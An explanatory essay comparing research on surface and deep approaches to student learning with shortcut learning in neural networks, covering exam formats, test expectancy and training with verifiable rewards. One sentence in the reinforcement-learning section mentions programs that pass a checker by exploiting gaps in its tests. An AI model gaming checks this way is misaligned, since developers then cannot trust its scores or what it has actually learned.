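# How exams and training signals push students and AI models toward surface or deep strategies

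## What do surface and deep strategies mean for students and for models?

In education research, a surface approach to learning means that students study to reproduce what they expect to be tested on, without seeking the meaning of the material. A deep approach means that they study to understand the material and to relate its parts to each other and to other knowledge. The distinction dates from the 1970s, and much of the research since then has been about whether the form of an assessment pushes students toward one or the other.

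Machine learning has a problem of much the same shape. Engineers train a model, such as the neural network behind an image classifier or a chatbot, by scoring its outputs and adjusting it toward better scores. The model may end up with the rule its designers had in mind. It may also end up with a shortcut, a decision rule that scores well on data like the training data and fails when conditions change. Grades and scores are both a training signal: whatever tells a learner how well it is doing and so shapes what it learns. Whether the research on grades helps to predict the effect of scores is an open question, and a good deal depends on how alike the two kinds of learner are. (The shared word "deep" is a coincidence. In computer science "deep learning" refers to networks with many layers, and it has no connection with the deep approach.)

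### Thirty readers and a newspaper article

Marton and Säljö describe the experiment behind the distinction in *Approaches to Learning*. They gave Swedish university students a newspaper article to read alone, without a time limit, and told them to expect questions afterwards. Dahlgren summarises the article in *Learning Conceptions and Outcomes*. An official investigation had found low pass rates in the arts and social sciences and proposed making those degrees more like vocational ones. The education professor who wrote the article re-analysed the data. He left out students over twenty-five, many of whom had probably never meant to graduate, and split the rest by university, sex, subject and school grades. Some groups passed about as often as medical students, and others did very badly. He concluded that any measures should target the weak groups and that a general reform was a mistake.

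The researchers asked each student to say in a sentence or two what the author meant. The answers fell into four levels:

- A: Only the groups with low pass rates need measures.
- B: Different groups need different measures.
- C: Somebody should do something about pass rates.
- D: Some groups of students differ from others.

Dahlgren points out that answers at levels A and B use the evidence to support a conclusion, while those at C and D only describe. A reader at level C had in effect taken the author to support the general reform he was arguing against, and a reader at level D had missed that he was arguing at all. Prior knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference, since the language was simple and the reform was widely debated in public.

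The interviewer also asked how the students had gone about reading. Some had tried to hold on to the words. One recalled thinking "I've got to hurry to get this done", although nobody had set a deadline. Others had looked for the author's point and stopped to ask whether one claim followed from another. Marton and Säljö sorted these accounts into surface and deep, left the doubtful ones in a middle column, and set them against the four levels:

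| Level of understanding | Surface | Not clear | Deep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 7 | 9 | 30 |

All nine deep readers reached A or B, and 13 of the 14 surface readers reached only C or D. The other seven cases were unclear, which is a large share of thirty. If each of them belonged in whichever group weakens the pattern most, 9 of 10 deep readers and 7 of 20 surface readers would have reached A or B, a weaker but still clear association.

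A more serious worry, which Marton and Säljö raise themselves, is circularity. They had looked for differences in the accounts of reading that would match the differences in understanding, so a close match is partly to be expected. Their colleague Svensson sorted the same interviews using his own categories and agreed with them on 29 of the 30 outcomes and 25 of the 30 approaches. This agreement is reassuring about the coding, but it does little to show that approach and outcome were judged independently, because Svensson also used evidence about outcome and process together.

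They cite later studies that assessed approach and outcome separately. In one, Van Rossum and Schenk had 69 first-year psychology students in the Netherlands read a long article about an eighteenth-century robber band. Two raters judged each student's approach from an answer about how the student had read the text, and the quality of understanding from answers to other questions about the article's essence and the author's intention. All 35 surface readers only listed or retold points, while 28 of the 34 deep readers related the points to each other. Even so, the two researchers doubted that anyone can really categorise such variables independently of each other.

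That doubt applies less to their multiple-choice results, because no rater had to judge the quality of an answer. On twelve questions that called for knowledge of the text, surface readers averaged 8.00 correct and deep readers 7.58. On twelve that also called for some insight, the averages were 6.11 and 7.36. The deep readers' advantage is much smaller than in the open answers, and it appears only on the questions that needed insight, so a test made up of the first twelve questions would not have shown it.

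A deep approach does not guarantee a better mark. Marton and Säljö report that in some subjects, students who studied piecemeal and worked hard did as well in exams as those who read for the overall meaning. In *A Critical Discussion of Deep and Surface Processing*, Dinsmore and Alexander (2012) describe the link between depth and performance across the wider literature as inconsistent and ambiguous. They examine possible reasons, including how researchers define and measure the two.

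Richardson (2015), in *Approaches to Learning or Levels of Processing*, objects that Marton and Säljö's original 1976 paper described how students processed texts in reading experiments, not their everyday studies, for which people often cite it. It is safest to read "surface" and "deep" as descriptions of what a learner does with a particular task, not as types of student. That reading also makes the comparison with models easier, since a network can also follow the intended rule on one task and a shortcut on another.

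### How engineers train and test a model

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. In supervised learning every training example comes with a label, the right answer. The network turns the example into a prediction, and a loss function turns the gap between prediction and label into a single number. For classification the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so 90% on the right answer costs about 0.1 and 50% costs about 0.7. Calculus then gives, for each parameter, the direction in which a tiny change would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step that way and repeats the process, often millions of times:

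$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size. The loss depends only on the outputs. Two networks that produce the same probabilities in quite different ways have the same loss on that data, so the loss can't be used to choose between them.

A language model first goes through this loop on a huge body of text, where the label is the next word or piece of a word. Further training follows, and developers increasingly look to this later stage for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific report of that name. One method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the same loop with given answers as the labels, so the model learns to imitate them.

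In reinforcement learning (RL) the model produces its own attempts, and training adjusts it toward the ones that score well. The score, or reward, can come from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a setup that replaces this second model with a program that checks the answer, and *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, gives the appeal of the change as removing both the subjectivity and the cost of human judgments. *ReSyn* (2026) sets out the procedure step by step:

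1. The model receives a question and generates several candidate answers.
2. The checking program gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. A gradient step makes the answers that scored 1 more likely and those that scored 0 less likely.

Many training systems compare each answer's reward with the average for all attempts at the same question. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer scores 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. The system updates the model in proportion to those differences. If all eight attempts are wrong, the differences are all zero, and the rewards for that question don't change the model.

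*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that this method suits mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proofs and games. The only failure it describes is an incorrect answer that passes the check, such as a program that exploits gaps in the tests. That seems too narrow, because a correct answer can come from a lucky guess or from a rule that works only on questions of that sort, and even a flawless checker will give it full reward.

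To find out what a model has learned, engineers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. In this kind of test, called an in-distribution test, the questions are new but come from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ from that source in some systematic way. For example, engineers might train a classifier on daytime photographs and test it on photographs taken at night.

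### Stars, moons and shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) bases the standard definition of a shortcut on the difference between the two kinds of test. It gives the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared in the other corners, because it had learned where stars appear and nothing useful about what they look like.

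Geirhos and colleagues place this result in a scheme of four sets of decision rules, each inside the one before:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones. "Call it a star if there is a white pixel" fails at once, because both shapes contain white pixels.
2. Rules that fit the training data. Some of these overfit, meaning that they give the right answer for the training pictures and the wrong one for new pictures of the same kind.
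3. Rules that also pass an in-distribution test. Going by position belongs here, and so does counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.
4. The intended rule, which for a human observer is to go by shape. It still works when position and size change.

A shortcut is a rule in the third set that falls outside the fourth. On the training pictures, position, shape and pixel count always give the same answers. Geirhos and colleagues write that the network cannot infer from such data which rule its designers intended. An in-distribution test of any size cannot distinguish these rules either. Training often settles on the shortcut even when the intended rule would fit equally well, and the reason depends on the architecture, data, loss and optimiser together. For example, a convolutional network could not have used position in this way, because it applies the same filters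 everywhere in a picture.

The same thing happens outside toy problems. One of their examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in some cases from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals.

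Large language models also rely on shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that models relied on links between sentence pattern and subject area, so a question's grammar helped determine the answer. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) try to remove a known shortcut after training. Their method uses a second model to rewrite each input so that the misleading feature changes, then takes a weighted average of the predictions across the rewrites. They prove that the best possible weights depend on the training data and, in general, can't be recovered from the trained model and unlabelled test cases alone. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites a related finding that models score higher on public mathematics benchmarks than on equivalent questions that haven't been made public. A high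 score on familiar material is therefore weak evidence about which rule produced it, though these findings don't show that the models lack real ability in mathematics or language.

### Alice, Bob and the essay question

Geirhos and colleagues compare models to students. In their example, Alice loves history and has spent weeks absorbed in Hannibal's campaigns, while Bob memorized the book chapter the night before the exam. Bob does better on the exam, which has a multiple-choice question about how many elephants Hannibal had. They call Bob's method surface learning and count it as a case of shortcut learning, because it works under narrow test conditions and fails under more general ones. They say the remedy in education is to replace multiple-choice questions with essays, which defeat rote learning and encourage understanding. They recommend out-of-distribution tests for the same purpose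 in models.

| | Student | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | A person preparing for an exam | A network with adjustable parameters |
| Training signal | Grades | Labels and losses, or rewards |
| Cheap strategy | Memorize what the exam is likely to ask | A shortcut, such as position in the picture |
| Intended strategy | Understand the material and relate its parts | The rule the designers had in mind, such as shape |
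| Test that tells them apart | Questions that need insight, including many essays | An out-of-distribution test |

The comparison between students and models holds up well as an account of measurement. Bob's grade and the star-and-moon network's test score are both misleading because two strategies can earn the same marks, so we can't tell from the marks which one the learner used. The Dutch results fit this, with one correction. Van Rossum and Schenk's insight questions separated deep readers from surface readers even though they were multiple-choice, so what a question requires seems to matter more here than whether the student chooses an answer or writes one.

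The comparison between students and models is much weaker as an account of how the strategies come about. A student prepares before the exam and so acts on a guess about it. In a later study at Lancaster University, one reader who had looked for names and figures explained, "I thought the questions would be about the facts in the article". Van Rossum and Schenk found the same pattern among students who said they had kept the coming questions in mind. Of those who expected knowledge questions, 13 read in a surface way and 3 in a deep way; of those who expected insight questions, 2 read in a surface way and 8 in a deep way. Whether they expected multiple choice or an essay made no such difference. The students reported their expectations only after reading, so some may have expected deep questions because they had read deeply. Still, these expectations are perceived demands, meaning what a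 learner believes an assessment will reward, and they can be wrong. When experiments changed the questions, some students moved in the intended direction, while others looked for the least that would satisfy the new demand.

In gradient descent, the network produces an output, the loss function or checking program scores it, and the optimiser then changes the parameters. No step corresponds to the student's guess. The network does not choose a way of learning, and a test that never enters the training loop has no effect on it. When researchers write that a network "exploits" a cue or "prefers" an easy rule, they are describing figuratively where this process tends to end up. A language model's input can include a description of how someone will grade its answer, and the answer may change accordingly, but earlier training produced that responsiveness by the same process of adjusting parameters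 after outputs were scored.

A teacher who announces an essay exam may change how students read that same week, but planning an out-of-distribution test doesn't change a network. The test will expose a shortcut, but removing the shortcut takes further training or a different model, and if the developer trains on examples like those in the test, the test is no longer out of distribution. A student who memorizes for an exam that rewards understanding has misjudged what the exam requires, and a clearer description of it might help. The network that sorted stars from moons by position did everything its training data required, and only different data, a different loss or a different architecture could have led it to use shape.

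## Does the form of an exam change how students study?

The Dutch students who read about the robber band adapted their studying to the questions they expected, but they had no course to pass. Evidence from real courses comes mostly from asking students how they prepared. Scouller (1998), in *The influence of assessment method on students' learning approaches*, surveyed 206 second-year education students whose course had both an assignment essay and a final multiple-choice exam. The students responded to each statement in the questionnaire twice, once about the essay and once about the exam. They reported using surface approaches more for the exam and deep approaches more for the essay. They also believed the exam tested factual knowledge and the essay tested higher levels of thinking.

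The same students described both assessments, so the contrast can't come from one group being more studious than another. Scouller then compared their answers with their marks and found that students who reported surface strategies for the essay tended to get lower marks on it, while students who reported deep strategies for the exam tended to do worse on the exam.

The simplest explanation is that the exam mainly tested recall of details, so time spent relating ideas to each other did little to raise marks. Another possibility is that a student who was struggling with the course had more reason to report trying to make sense of it. Whatever the cause, the exam marks gave these students no reason to study more deeply next time.

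### An essay in an exam hall

A multiple-choice exam differs from an assignment essay in both question type and conditions. Students usually answer exam questions from memory, under a time limit and without having seen them beforehand. Scouller (2000), in *The Influence of Assessment on Student Learning*, draws on three studies that help to separate the effects of question type and conditions. Each compared an assignment essay with an exam, which used multiple-choice questions in the first study, short answers in the second and essays in the third. In the third study, 167 psychology students at the University of Sydney wrote essays for both the assignment and the exam in a course on the history and philosophy of their subject. They still reported more surface study for the exam, as students had in the other two studies.

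The type of question can't explain a difference between two essays, so exam conditions probably account for part of what Scouller found with multiple choice. It is harder to say how large a part, because her summary of the questionnaire results gives only their direction.

The students' written comments suggest that time limits and unknown questions matter. Of the 162 students whose explanations Scouller analysed, 104 preferred the assignment and 58 the exam. The most common complaint from the first group (45 comments) was that the exam encouraged them to reproduce material, and many blamed the lack of time. One objected to "writing 2 essays in 55-60 minutes". Another said that not knowing the question had made it impossible to study any part of the course in detail.

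But question type also seems to matter. Among the 58 who preferred the essay exam, the most common reason was that it called for higher-level thinking. Scouller did not find this for either of the other kinds of exam.

Comparing exam preparation with work on an assignment raises a further problem. Students can hardly write an assignment essay without reading several sources and building an argument from them, and a questionnaire is likely to count these activities as a deep approach. Part of the gap may therefore come from the tasks themselves rather than from students caring more about understanding when they wrote the assignment.

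### The trouble with asking students

All of this evidence relies on students' own reports, and students may misremember how they studied or give the answer that sounds more conscientious. That makes questionnaires an obvious concern among the measurement problems that Dinsmore and Alexander considered. Jensen, McDaniel and colleagues (2014), in *Teaching to the Test…or Testing to Teach*, cite a 2010 review by Joughin that reached a similarly mixed conclusion. Joughin found reasonable support for the claim that assessment influences how students study, but most of the studies had weaknesses that limit how far their results generalise. Jensen and colleagues add that this research does little to identify causes.

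Research on a different habit, changing answers during a test, suggests how self-reports can mislead. In one earlier experiment, students had to justify their answers to multiple-choice questions, and about three-quarters said afterwards that this had led them to change answers at least some of the time. Hardy, Kostal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Bubble*, gave a similar test to 298 students and recorded every change of answer. Students who had to justify their answers were not detectably more likely to change them than students who didn't. Since 89% of students across both groups changed at least one answer, the students in the earlier experiment may well have been right that they changed answers but wrong that having to justify them was the reason.

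There is a similar risk with Scouller's questionnaires, because a student who believes multiple-choice exams are about memorizing may report having memorized even if they didn't. A stronger test is to compare how much students learn when they face different exams.

### Two biology courses

Two American studies measured this by giving two classes different exams during a course and the same questions at the end. In *Multiple-Choice Exams*, Stanger-Hall (2012) compared two sections of an introductory biology class at the University of Georgia. The same instructor taught both, with the same assignments and study tips. One section, with 282 participating students, had only multiple-choice exams. The other, with 192, had exams that also included constructed-response questions, which require students to produce their own answers. Students did not know about the difference when they enrolled. Both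 sections answered the same 90 multiple-choice questions in their final exams, none of which had appeared in earlier exams.

Jensen and colleagues instead varied what the questions required. In one section of a general biology course (84 students), the 14 weekly quizzes and three unit exams tested only memory. In the other (85 students), they required students to apply, analyse or evaluate what they knew. The unit exams in both sections were multiple choice.

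A typical memory question asked for the haploid number in humans, the number of chromosomes in a sperm or egg cell (23). The corresponding higher-level question gave the weight of the DNA in a human sperm cell, about 3.3 picograms, and asked for the weight of a typical chromosome. To answer it, students had to remember 23 and realize that they should divide by it.

| Questions in the shared final exam | Multiple-choice-only or memory-based exams | Mixed-format or higher-level exams |
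|---|---|---|
| Stanger-Hall: 61 lower-level | 66.5% | 68.8% |
| Stanger-Hall: 29 higher-level | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| Stanger-Hall: all 90 | 64.2% | 67.4% |
| Jensen and colleagues: 20 memory | 59% | 63% |
| Jensen and colleagues: 21 higher-level | 41% | 46% |

The differences are small. Stanger-Hall found a difference of fewer than three questions out of 90, and Jensen and colleagues found a difference of about one question in each half of the final, which they equate with the step from a B to a B+. The more demanding exams did not reduce students' factual knowledge in either study, and Jensen and colleagues found a significant gain on the memory questions too. They suggest that students who prepare to apply a concept have to learn the facts first, and then remember them better because they have used them.

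Stanger-Hall also surveyed how students studied. Both sections reported studying about three hours a week, half of what the instructor recommended, and using about the same number of passive methods. The section with mixed exams reported using more active methods in three of the four surveys. If those reports are accurate, the exam changed how students studied but had little effect on how long they studied. Students in the mixed-exam section disliked the constructed-response questions, and Stanger-Hall thinks this contributed to their lower ratings of the class and the instructor.

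Neither study assigned students to sections at random. In the biology course that Jensen and colleagues studied, the higher-level section began with better scores on a test of scientific reasoning (19.4 against 17.8 out of 24). Adjusting the final scores for this reduced the overall effect size, roughly the share of the variation in those scores that went with the type of exam, from 0.072 to 0.041. Stanger-Hall adjusted for grade point average and gender, and the difference remained. But researchers can adjust only for what they have measured, and adjusting for motivation as well might have reduced the effect in Jensen and colleagues' study further.

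Each study also compared only one class with one other class, a problem that more students per section wouldn't solve. Anything peculiar to one class, such as a livelier group of students or a better time of day, affects all its scores together. Stanger-Hall's two sections also differed in size. Because the studies agree, differences like these are less likely to explain both results.

*The Greatest Learning Return on Your Pedagogical Investment*, a broader comparison of university classes, did not find the same effect. Students did not gain more higher-order skills in classes whose exam questions were at a higher cognitive level. However, the vast majority of the instructors set low-level exams, so there was little variation from which to detect an effect. Low-level exams seem to be typical. Jensen and colleagues cite a survey of 77 introductory biology courses in which 93% of the questions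 required only remembering or understanding.

### Expecting a test and taking one

Exams during a course could affect what students know at the end in two main ways. Students who expect a certain kind of question may study differently for it. Taking a test is also practice, because retrieving something from memory usually strengthens it more than rereading it does, which psychologists call the testing effect. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two. The difference matters for the comparison with models, because practice is closer to how a network learns than studying for an expected kind of question is.

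To isolate the effect of practice, researchers need to hold students' expectations about the test constant. In *Supporting comprehension*, Hildenbrand and Wiley (2025) did this by telling all 116 students that they would take a test of understanding two days after reading a text about volcanoes. After reading, one group answered five multiple-choice questions, another judged 20 true-or-false statements based on the same answer options, and a third reread the text. The practice questions required students to infer things the text did not state.

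Two days later, both groups that had practised wrote better essays on why volcanoes erupt than the group that had reread. In a second experiment, which ended with short-answer questions instead of an essay, only multiple-choice practice was clearly better than rereading. In a third, with 297 students, multiple-choice practice again worked better than true-or-false practice, with or without feedback. Hildenbrand and Wiley suggest that students reason more when they can compare several options and know that only one is right. So a closed format can help students produce their own explanations if its questions require inference.

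The benefit of practice may be narrow, however. In the classroom study *Testing Effect on High-Level Cognitive Skills*, 149 biology students all took higher-level exams during the term. The final exam covered topics from those exams and topics they had left out. Students did better on higher-level questions about the previously tested topics, but they didn't remember the facts about those topics any better.

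This comparison can't show whether the exams changed how students studied the whole course, because such a change would affect both sets of topics alike. It does suggest that practice alone may not explain the better factual scores that Jensen and colleagues found. Different studying or a difference between their two classes could explain them.

Experiments on expectation go back to Meyer's work in 1934 and 1936. According to Garcia Marques (2015), Meyer found that students who expected an essay did better than those who expected multiple choice, whichever test they then took. Middlebrooks, Murayama and Castel (2017), in *Test Expectancy and Memory for Important Information*, randomly assigned 48 students to expect one of two memory tests. The students saw lists of 20 words, each worth 1 to 10 points, and tried to score as many points as possible. After each of the first four lists, half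 had to recall the words and half had to pick them out from a display of 40. The second group averaged 86% correct.

After the fifth list, this recognition group unexpectedly had to recall the words too. They recalled 30%, while the students who had expected recall all along recalled 42%. They had also paid little attention to the points. Among students who expected recall, each extra point a word was worth raised the odds of remembering it by about 37%, but in the recognition group a word's value made no detectable difference. The high recognition scores had not revealed this, just as the star-and-moon network's test score had not revealed its shortcut. Students who had started with recognition continued to pay less attention to value even after they knew that all further tests would require recall.

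Every list contained new words, so the earlier tests can't have strengthened memory for the fifth. The recall group had practised recalling lists, but they remembered 38% of their first list, before any practice, which suggests that practice doesn't explain the whole gap. In a second experiment, the recall group remembered 34% of the first list and the recognition group remembered 30% of the list on the surprise test, a less convincing difference.

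The recognition test in that second experiment was also harder, because it included similar words such as "shove" and "hovel" alongside "shovel". Students preparing for it remembered more of the valuable words than the recognition group in the first experiment had. They seem to have responded to the test's difficulty as well as its format. This fits the pattern among Van Rossum and Schenk's readers.

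People who expect recall may try harder because they tend to think of it as the harder test, but Finley (2010), in *Adaptive and qualitative changes in encoding strategy with experience*, found evidence that effort is not the whole explanation. Undergraduates studied pairs of words. One kind of test showed them the first word of each pair and asked for the second, while the other asked for all the second words without prompts. After four rounds with one kind of test, some students got the other kind without warning. On each kind of test, the students who had expected it did better than those who had not. If effort had been the only difference, the same group should have done better on both. Middlebrooks and colleagues note that learners in this line of research who expected no prompts reported deliberately ignoring the first words.

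Researchers can also keep learners from knowing which task to expect. *Evaluating the Contributions of Task Expectancy in the Testing and Guessing Benefits* describes experiments by Huff, Balota and Hutchison in which earlier tests improved later recognition of word lists, compared with restudying. The benefit disappeared when learners found out which task they faced only after studying each list. In that setting, the apparent effect of practice seems to have depended on knowing the task in advance.

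These experiments are good evidence that an expected test changes how people study, but weaker evidence about understanding, because a list of unrelated words offers little to understand. Ignoring half of every word pair is an efficient response to one kind of test, but it isn't a deep approach. *Questions for Assessing Higher-Order Cognitive Skills* reports a 1990 finding by Nolen and Haladyna that is closer to ordinary study. Students who expected multiple choice took notes on facts and details, while those who expected an essay concentrated on main ideas. However, attempts to induce a deep approach have sometimes failed.

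The advantage of expecting a recall test is also less consistent with realistic material. Middlebrooks and colleagues point out that in a number of classroom studies, whether students got the format they expected mattered more than whether that format was open-ended. If so, Stanger-Hall's multiple-choice section should have done better on the shared multiple-choice questions, but it did worse.

The test conditions students expect can matter as well as the questions they expect, which fits Scouller's third study. Agarwal and Roediger, in *Expectancy of an open-book test decreases performance on a delayed closed-book test*, found that students who expected to have the material in front of them did worse when later tested without it. Students in Scouller's study valued the chance to work with sources at home, which may well encourage understanding but may also leave them remembering less.

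### Measuring knowledge and shaping study

Multiple-choice questions can still be a good measure of what people know. In *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice*, Goecke, Staab and colleagues (2022) presented general knowledge questions in three forms: with four options, a blank space, or a blank space plus a hint such as the first letter of the answer. People found the open questions harder, but the pattern of scores suggested that all three forms measured the same knowledge, so people who did well on one form tended to do well on the others.

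Earlier research conflicts on this point. Goecke and colleagues cite one study in which multiple-choice scores explained only half of the variation in essay scores, and a meta-analysis in which the two formats correlated almost perfectly if they used the same question. The findings may be compatible, since an essay question often requires something that the multiple-choice questions on the same course do not.

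Essays also have weaknesses. *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place*, a review of exams in clinical medicine, accepts that multiple choice can't capture problems with several solutions or none. But essays long enough to capture them would leave time for only one or two questions, which would cover little of the course, and the scores would depend on the marker's judgment.

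Students who get the same score on two exam formats may still have thought differently. Schauber, Hautz and colleagues (2021), in *Do different response formats affect how test takers approach a clinical reasoning*, asked 54 medical students to diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. Half the students, selected at random, chose each diagnosis from a list of 20, and the others typed their own. Earlier research on identical cases had found a correlation of 0.83 between scores in the two formats. Schauber and colleagues still found that students approached the cases differently depending on the format, and noted that "very different processes might still lead to the same scores".

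An exam format can therefore measure knowledge well and still worsen how students acquire it. Research on validity mostly concerns measurement. For example, the people who answered general knowledge questions for Goecke and colleagues had no course to prepare for, so the question format can't have affected what they had learned beforehand.

The correlation between the two formats would also stay the same if a multiple-choice exam reduced every student's learning by the same small amount, because the best student would still come first in either format. Stanger-Hall used multiple-choice questions to detect the harm she attributes to multiple-choice exams, which makes sense only if the questions measure knowledge reasonably well.

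A university could therefore keep multiple choice for its reliability but change what students have to do. One way is to write harder questions, as Jensen and colleagues did. Another is to require students to give a reason for each answer, which improved immediate scores by 0.54 and 0.31 of a standard deviation in two earlier controlled experiments.

Hardy and colleagues could not confirm the benefit of justifying answers in two experiments, with 105 and 298 students. In the larger one, writing justifications multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.08 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.32), so a small benefit remains possible. Students who wrote justifications took about three times as long on each question. The justifications may still be useful to a teacher. When Hardy and colleagues reanalysed the two earlier experiments, the odds of a correct answer were about twice as high when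 students gave a conceptual reason as when they admitted to guessing.

In both of their own experiments, Hardy and colleagues had students read the text first and then justify their answers during the test. This tested whether explaining an answer improves it. A student who knows for a whole term that every answer will need a reason might study differently from the start, and this could improve learning even if writing the reasons doesn't raise the test score.

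## Why is a deep approach harder to induce than a surface one?

In a 1976 experiment that Marton and Säljö describe, Marton tried to change how students approached a text while they were reading it. He had noticed that deep readers ask themselves certain questions as they read, and he thought other students might start to read deeply too if they had to answer the same questions.

Thirty students on a one-year social science course read the first chapter of a political science textbook they were about to study. Marton randomly assigned half of them to answer questions between the chapter's five sections. They had to divide each section into sub-sections, summarise each sub-section in a sentence or two, explain how the sub-sections were related, and summarise the whole section. The other half only read the chapter. Both groups then took a test of what they remembered, and another more than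 two months later on average.

| Items correct (three raters' counts added together) | Answered questions while reading | Only read |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 34.5 | 45.7 |
| After about two months | 21.0 | 30.2 |

Answering the questions reduced how much students remembered by about a quarter at first and 30% later. Chance is an unlikely explanation for either result, even with groups of 15 (p < 0.01 on both tests).

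Marton and Säljö think the students found a way to answer the questions without reading deeply. The same questions followed every section, so students knew what they would be asked and read just closely enough to mention what each part was about. Answering the questions had become the purpose of reading, which Marton called a "transformation of means into ends".

The results fit this explanation, but they also fit others. For example, stopping to write answers may have broken the students' concentration. A third group that answered different questions after each section would have helped show whether predictability was the cause. The test also measured how much students remembered, so it is better evidence that they retained fewer facts than that they understood less.

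### Forty students and two kinds of question

Säljö had already tried a less direct method. He gave 40 university students several chapters of an education textbook and asked questions after each one. One group got questions about details, such as names, percentages, terminology and lists of causes. The other had to show how the conclusions followed from the argument, judge whether the reasoning was sound, and recall and briefly summarise each chapter. After a final chapter, both groups answered both kinds of question.

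Most students said they had adapted to the questions, and their work on the final chapter was consistent with this. The group with factual questions moved to a surface approach, as Säljö expected. In the other group, only about half understood the demands as he had intended. The rest concentrated on the most obvious task, the summary, and by the end could summarise a chapter but not show that they understood it.

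These students turned a task meant to provoke understanding into a routine that met its visible requirements, which Marton and Säljö call technification. They argue that summarising and looking for the main point are symptoms of a deep approach, which comes from a person's whole attitude to what learning from a text involves. Getting students to summarise and look for the main point doesn't necessarily change that attitude.

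Another, simpler reason the factual questions worked more reliably is that a student has to pay attention to the percentages in a chapter to list them from memory. Meeting the demand is therefore nearly the same as reading in the expected way. But a student can write a passable summary without following the argument, so asking for one induces a deep approach only if the marker notices whether the student followed it and the student expects them to notice.

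On this view, deep approaches are hard to induce when a task has a low-effort solution, and Säljö's second group had one available after every chapter. Säljö didn't test the questions about the argument without the summary, so the experiment can't show how well those questions would have worked alone.

Some attempts to induce a deep approach have gone better. In *Students’ perceptions about evaluation and assessment in higher education*, Struyven, Dochy and Janssens (2005) reviewed 36 empirical studies and cite one, Thomas and Bain (1984), that contradicts the Swedish experiments. Students in that study generally shifted from a surface approach toward a deep one when their course replaced multiple-choice exams with essays. The harder exams in the two American biology courses also produced small gains. Even so, researchers in this literature seem to have had no trouble getting students to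 memorize.

### The same demand, read differently

Everyone in Säljö's second group got the same questions, so the differences within the group must have come from the students. Marton and Säljö attributed them to what students thought the task demanded, which depends on their past experience of similar tasks and their ideas about what learning is. In later interviews, Säljö found that some adults saw learning as taking in more knowledge or memorizing it, while others saw it as finding meaning or understanding reality.

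Van Rossum and Schenk looked for the same ideas about learning among 69 students who read an article. Of the 29 who saw learning as gaining knowledge or memorizing, 25 took a surface approach to the article. Of the 25 who saw it as finding meaning or understanding reality, 23 took a deep approach. The other 15 saw learning as acquiring facts and methods for later use, and they split almost evenly between the two approaches. Reading one article is unlikely to have changed a student's idea of learning, so the idea probably came before the approach. However, the researchers judged both from what the students told them.

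This suggests that teachers should make clear that an assessment rewards understanding, but students can get that message and still not act on it. Struyven and colleagues describe interviews in which students said that new kinds of assessment called for deeper learning than they were doing. Several said they didn't have the time, and some freely admitted they weren't motivated enough.

Gijbels, Segers and Struyf found something similar in 2008 in a teacher-training course whose teaching and assessment were designed to make students build up knowledge for themselves. By the end, students thought the assessment demanded more depth than they had first thought, yet they reported more surface study. Baeten, Kyndt and colleagues (2010), in *Using student-centred learning environments to stimulate deep approaches to learning*, call it surprising that the more students stopped seeing assessment as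 reproducing material, the more their surface approach tended to increase. One possible reason is that students who realised how much the course expected of them felt less able to keep up, but a correlation can't confirm that.

Students' approaches may also shape how they perceive an assessment. Baeten and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which students who intended to study in a surface way saw the assessment as requiring surface study, whether it used knowledge questions or cases to analyse. If students who plan to memorize tend to see any exam as a memory test, changing the exam won't necessarily change how they see it.

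### Workload, interest and habit

The findings are most consistent for workload. All but one of the workload studies that Baeten and colleagues reviewed linked a workload that students considered excessive to more surface study, less deep study or both. Students who are short of time may memorize as a shortcut, but the effect could also run the other way, because these studies mostly measured how heavy the work felt, and a course probably feels heavier to someone who is trying to memorize it without understanding it. Baeten and colleagues call for experiments that vary the workload itself.

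Interest and anxiety also affect which approach students take. Marton and Säljö describe an experiment by Fransson, who had education students and sociology students read a text about the education department's exam system. He told half of each group that they would have to give an oral report on video, with the equipment in plain view. In the end, everyone wrote down what they remembered instead. The students' own reactions had more effect than the threat or the choice of topic, since some education students were bored and some people didn't mind the camera. In the group without the threat, everyone who was interested and not anxious took a deep approach. Everyone who felt threatened, anxious and uninterested took a surface approach.

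Students also bring habits to a course, and the approach they report at the start predicts the one they report later. In a 2005 study by Wilson and Fowler, which Baeten and colleagues summarise, students with a deep approach kept it in both a conventional course and one based on projects and learning groups. Students with a surface approach used more deep strategies in the project course, but their motives did not become deeper. That looks like a mild form of technification, although better strategies may still be useful whatever the motive.

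All this may help explain some disappointing results with newer kinds of assessment. Baeten and colleagues found three studies that measured students' approaches before and after courses with portfolios, group assignments, case-based exams or peer assessment. Educators had introduced these methods to encourage deep study, but surface study increased.

The assessment may not have caused the increase in surface study. In one of the three studies, surface study also increased when a multiple-choice exam followed a course that used the new teaching methods, but it did not change significantly when the same kind of exam followed lectures. The unfamiliar teaching, or the extra work that came with it, could therefore be responsible. Baeten and colleagues suggest another reason: students could often do well in these assessments without a deep approach.

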